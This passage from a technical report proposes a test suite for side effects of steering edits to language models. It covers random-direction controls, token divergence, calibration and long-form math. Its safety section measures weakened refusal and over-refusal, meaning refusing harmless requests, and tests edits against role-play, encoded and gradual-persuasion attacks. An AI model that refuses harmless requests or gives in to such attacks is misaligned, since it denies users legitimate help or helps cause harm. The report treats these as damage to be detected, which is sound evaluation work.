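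The forecast was worse at finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviors it ranked highest for a new edit, 25% to 34% were among the most strongly affected. Listing the behaviors that had changed most under other edits did better, at 42% to 54%, because some behaviors respond to almost any steering. However, this method requires measurements from earlier edits to the same model. Either method can help decide what to test first, but neither is accurate enough to justify skipping a test.

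### A proposed test suite

The checks below form a proposed test suite. Researchers already use the checks marked "Established" to evaluate steered or compressed models. "Proposal" marks a check, or part of one, that would be new as a standard requirement for rescaling, rotation and clamping.

| Test | Damage or error it catches | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, run twice | Noise mistaken for an effect | Established |
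| Random direction of equal size | Harm that any disturbance would cause | Established; matching both size and norm is a proposal |
| Same angle at another norm | Effects of direction credited to the norm | Proposal, based on one experiment |
| Prompt with the same aim | An edit that does worse than an instruction | Established; matching the effect is a proposal |
| Share of ordinary tokens edited | A clamp or gate that acts on the wrong text | Proposal |
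| Per-token divergence and its worst cases | Changes that cancel out, and rare collapses | Established for compression; a proposal here |
| Calibration | Too much or too little confidence | Established measure; a proposal here |
| Long answers in math and code | Small errors that build up | Established |
| Harmful and harmless requests | Weakened refusal and over-refusal | Established |
| Long conversations | Repetition and delayed failures | Established in a few studies |
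| Other languages | Damage that English prompts understate | Established in a few studies |
| Behaviors chosen by forecast | Side effects nobody thought to test | Proposal |
| Settings chosen on separate data | Luck mistaken for preserved ability | Established |

### Controls

An unedited model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs because of random sampling or the way the software groups requests. The experimenter therefore needs to run the original model twice and count the answers that change. If 3% change without an edit and 11% change with one, only about 8 percentage points need explaining. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures this baseline rate of change for a small decision-making model, following earlier work that counts only changes beyond those caused by restarts, batching and different software.

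We also need evidence that a test suite can detect damage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) bases its design on a method that combines a null test on two samples from the same model with positive controls, changes known to have an effect. For steering, a natural positive control is the same edit at several times its normal strength, and a suite that finds no damage there is too weak.

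Steering along a random direction as a control shows whether the harm comes from the chosen direction. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, random directions moved the judged scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects in that study did not come from disturbing the model in general. However, that control was small, and a single random direction can be unusually harmless, so testing ten would give a better idea of the range of effects.

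For rotation, a random control of "equal size" turns each hidden state by the same angle toward a random direction. For a clamp, it adds a random vector as long as the clamp's change to the same tokens. Suppose a floor raises (2, 4) to (5, 4), a change of length 3 that takes the norm from 4.47 to 6.40. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the hidden state, so a change of length 3 along it gives a norm of only about 5.39. One version of the control should therefore match the length of the change, and another should also rescale the result to the clamp's norm.

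A purely random direction is also a lenient comparison, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that turning hidden states toward heavily used directions did more damage. SteerScope's control, the difference between random halves of real examples, is probably stricter because it follows variation found in real hidden states.

An experimenter can test whether the norm matters by keeping each edited state's direction fixed and multiplying its norm by several factors, such as 0.9, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. If preserving the norm protects the model, damage should be lowest at a factor of 1. This control is worth including because Aparin and Gaintseva found that the original norm was not the best one when steering was strong.

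The last control is to prompt the model for the same behavior. The results from SteerScope and Auto Steer justify this control, but the comparison is fair only if the prompt and the edit change the behavior equally. The experimenter could write several prompts of different strengths, measure how much each changes the behavior, and compare the edit with the prompt whose effect is closest to the edit's.

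### Tests on ordinary text

The test that takes the least compute is to count how often a clamp or gate acts on text it should leave alone. The experimenter runs the edited model on everyday chat, code, math, fiction and other languages, and records the share of tokens edited and the size of the changes for each kind of text. The first token needs a separate figure because its norm is unusual. If the model has clamps at several layers, they all have to stay on during the count, because each clamp changes the input to the next.

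A clamp that acts on only 1% of tokens, independently from token to token, will still act on at least one token in about 99% of 500-token answers. The evidence for this test comes from the honesty edit that acted on exam questions in Llama 3.3 70B and lowered the model's accuracy. If the share is high, the clamp can't be called safe on the grounds that it rarely acts, though the changes may be too small to do damage.

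Per-token divergence measures how far the edit changes the model's predictions. Both versions read the same fixed text, and the experimenter compares their probabilities for the next token at every position. A good measure is total variation:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where p and q are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to token x. If the original gives three tokens 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the edited model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the total variation is 0.1.

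*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so an average of 0.03 means the most likely token changes at about 3% of positions.

KL divergence, the more common measure, was harder to interpret. Almeida Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different base models and texts. In 11% of pairs, KL was lower for the model with more changed choices, compared with 1% for total variation. The comparison did not include steering, so these results would need checking for rotation and clamping.

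Average total variation can also hide rare, severe changes. If the prediction changes completely at one token in 1,000 and stays the same at the rest, the average is 0.001, the same as if every prediction had changed by a negligible 0.001. The report should therefore include the 99th and 99.9th percentiles and list the worst sequences. The largest loss on any token can distinguish a bad prediction from a catastrophic one, which total variation can't do because it never exceeds 1.

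The test needs enough text to catch rare failures. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm failed on three of 10,000 sequences. At that rate, a test on 1,000 sequences has a 26% chance of including a failure, while a test on 10,000 has a 95% chance. The sample should also include text that differs from the data used to build the edit, such as source code, legal documents and unusual runs of tabs and line breaks.

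Calibration is worth testing because a change in the norm can make a model more or less confident without changing its first choice. The experimenter groups answers by the probability the model gives them and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on 100 answers and gets 80 right, the gap is 10 points. The main evidence for including this test is that GPT-2 Medium is overconfident without LayerNorm, a problem that none of SteerScope's 15 metrics would detect. The experimenter should use the same questions before and after the edit, because a harder set can change the gap by itself.

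### Tests on written answers

Truthfulness steering did far more damage to written math than to multiple-choice scores. If each step of a solution has a 99% chance of being right, a 50-step solution has a 61% chance of containing no error. Dutta and colleagues found the same contrast in compressed models, where 12% to 30% of math answers flipped, compared with 2% to 4% of trivia answers.

The test suite should include math problems hard enough that the original model fails some, and programming tasks whose solutions the experimenter can run. The output limit should be long enough for the models to finish their answers. It also helps to record wrong, missing and misformatted answers separately, since a format error is easier to fix than a loss of reasoning.

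Safety tests should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The judge should sort answers into harmful help, harmless help, refusals and incoherent text, because a model that writes gibberish would otherwise look safe. SteerScope's results are a reason to measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) directly, because methods' rankings on it correlated weakly or negatively with their rankings on most other side effects.

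The test needs many harmful requests because failure rates may be low. If 100 requests produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be about 3%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100 requests per version of the model if each version gets its own sample. The requests should include plain questions, role-play, encoded text and gradual persuasion, since an edit may work against one kind of attack and fail against another.

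Long conversations reveal problems that don't appear in a single answer, such as the growing repetition under a fixed compassion vector. A reasonable test would use conversations of 20 turns or more on work, personal problems and fiction, with several runs of both the edited and the unedited model. A simulated user should respond to what the model just wrote, because a fixed script can't show how an early change affects later turns. The experimenter should treat each conversation, not each turn, as one observation.

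Tests in other languages should compare the edited and unedited models in the same language, as Yang and colleagues did. Otherwise, a model's weaker Korean could look like damage from the edit. The tests should include some languages the model handles well and some it handles poorly. Clamps need this test as much as additive steering does, because a threshold set on English answers may fall in a different part of another language's range of values.

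A forecast can help the experimenter choose which behaviors to check beyond these tests. The experimenter could check the ten with the largest predicted changes, plus ten chosen at random to find changes the forecast missed. The published forecasting method is designed for edits that add one fixed vector. It might be extended to rotation or clamping by replacing that vector with the average change the edit makes on a sample of text, but this is untested.

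### Choosing settings and deciding whether an edit passes

The experimenter needs separate data for finding the direction, for choosing the layers, strength and threshold, and for one final test. Ding and colleagues, for example, choose a strength on held-out data and keep it fixed for every later test. If the experimenter changes the threshold after seeing the final test results, the new threshold needs to be tested on fresh data.

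Testers should also set the largest acceptable loss before the final test. A result may be "not significant" only because the test was small. In the example with 60 answers turned wrong and 50 turned right, the drop of 1 point is well within chance. But the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 3, so the test can't show that the loss is less than 2 points. An edit passes an equivalence test only if the data rule out a loss larger than the chosen limit.

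Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 64% with 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level. Standard corrections, such as the two in *evalci*, reduce that risk but make real damage easier to miss. A safer rule is to require the edit to pass every equivalence test. This needs no correction, because a lucky result on one test can't make up for a failure on another. However, each test needs enough data, or a harmless edit will fail because the results are too uncertain.
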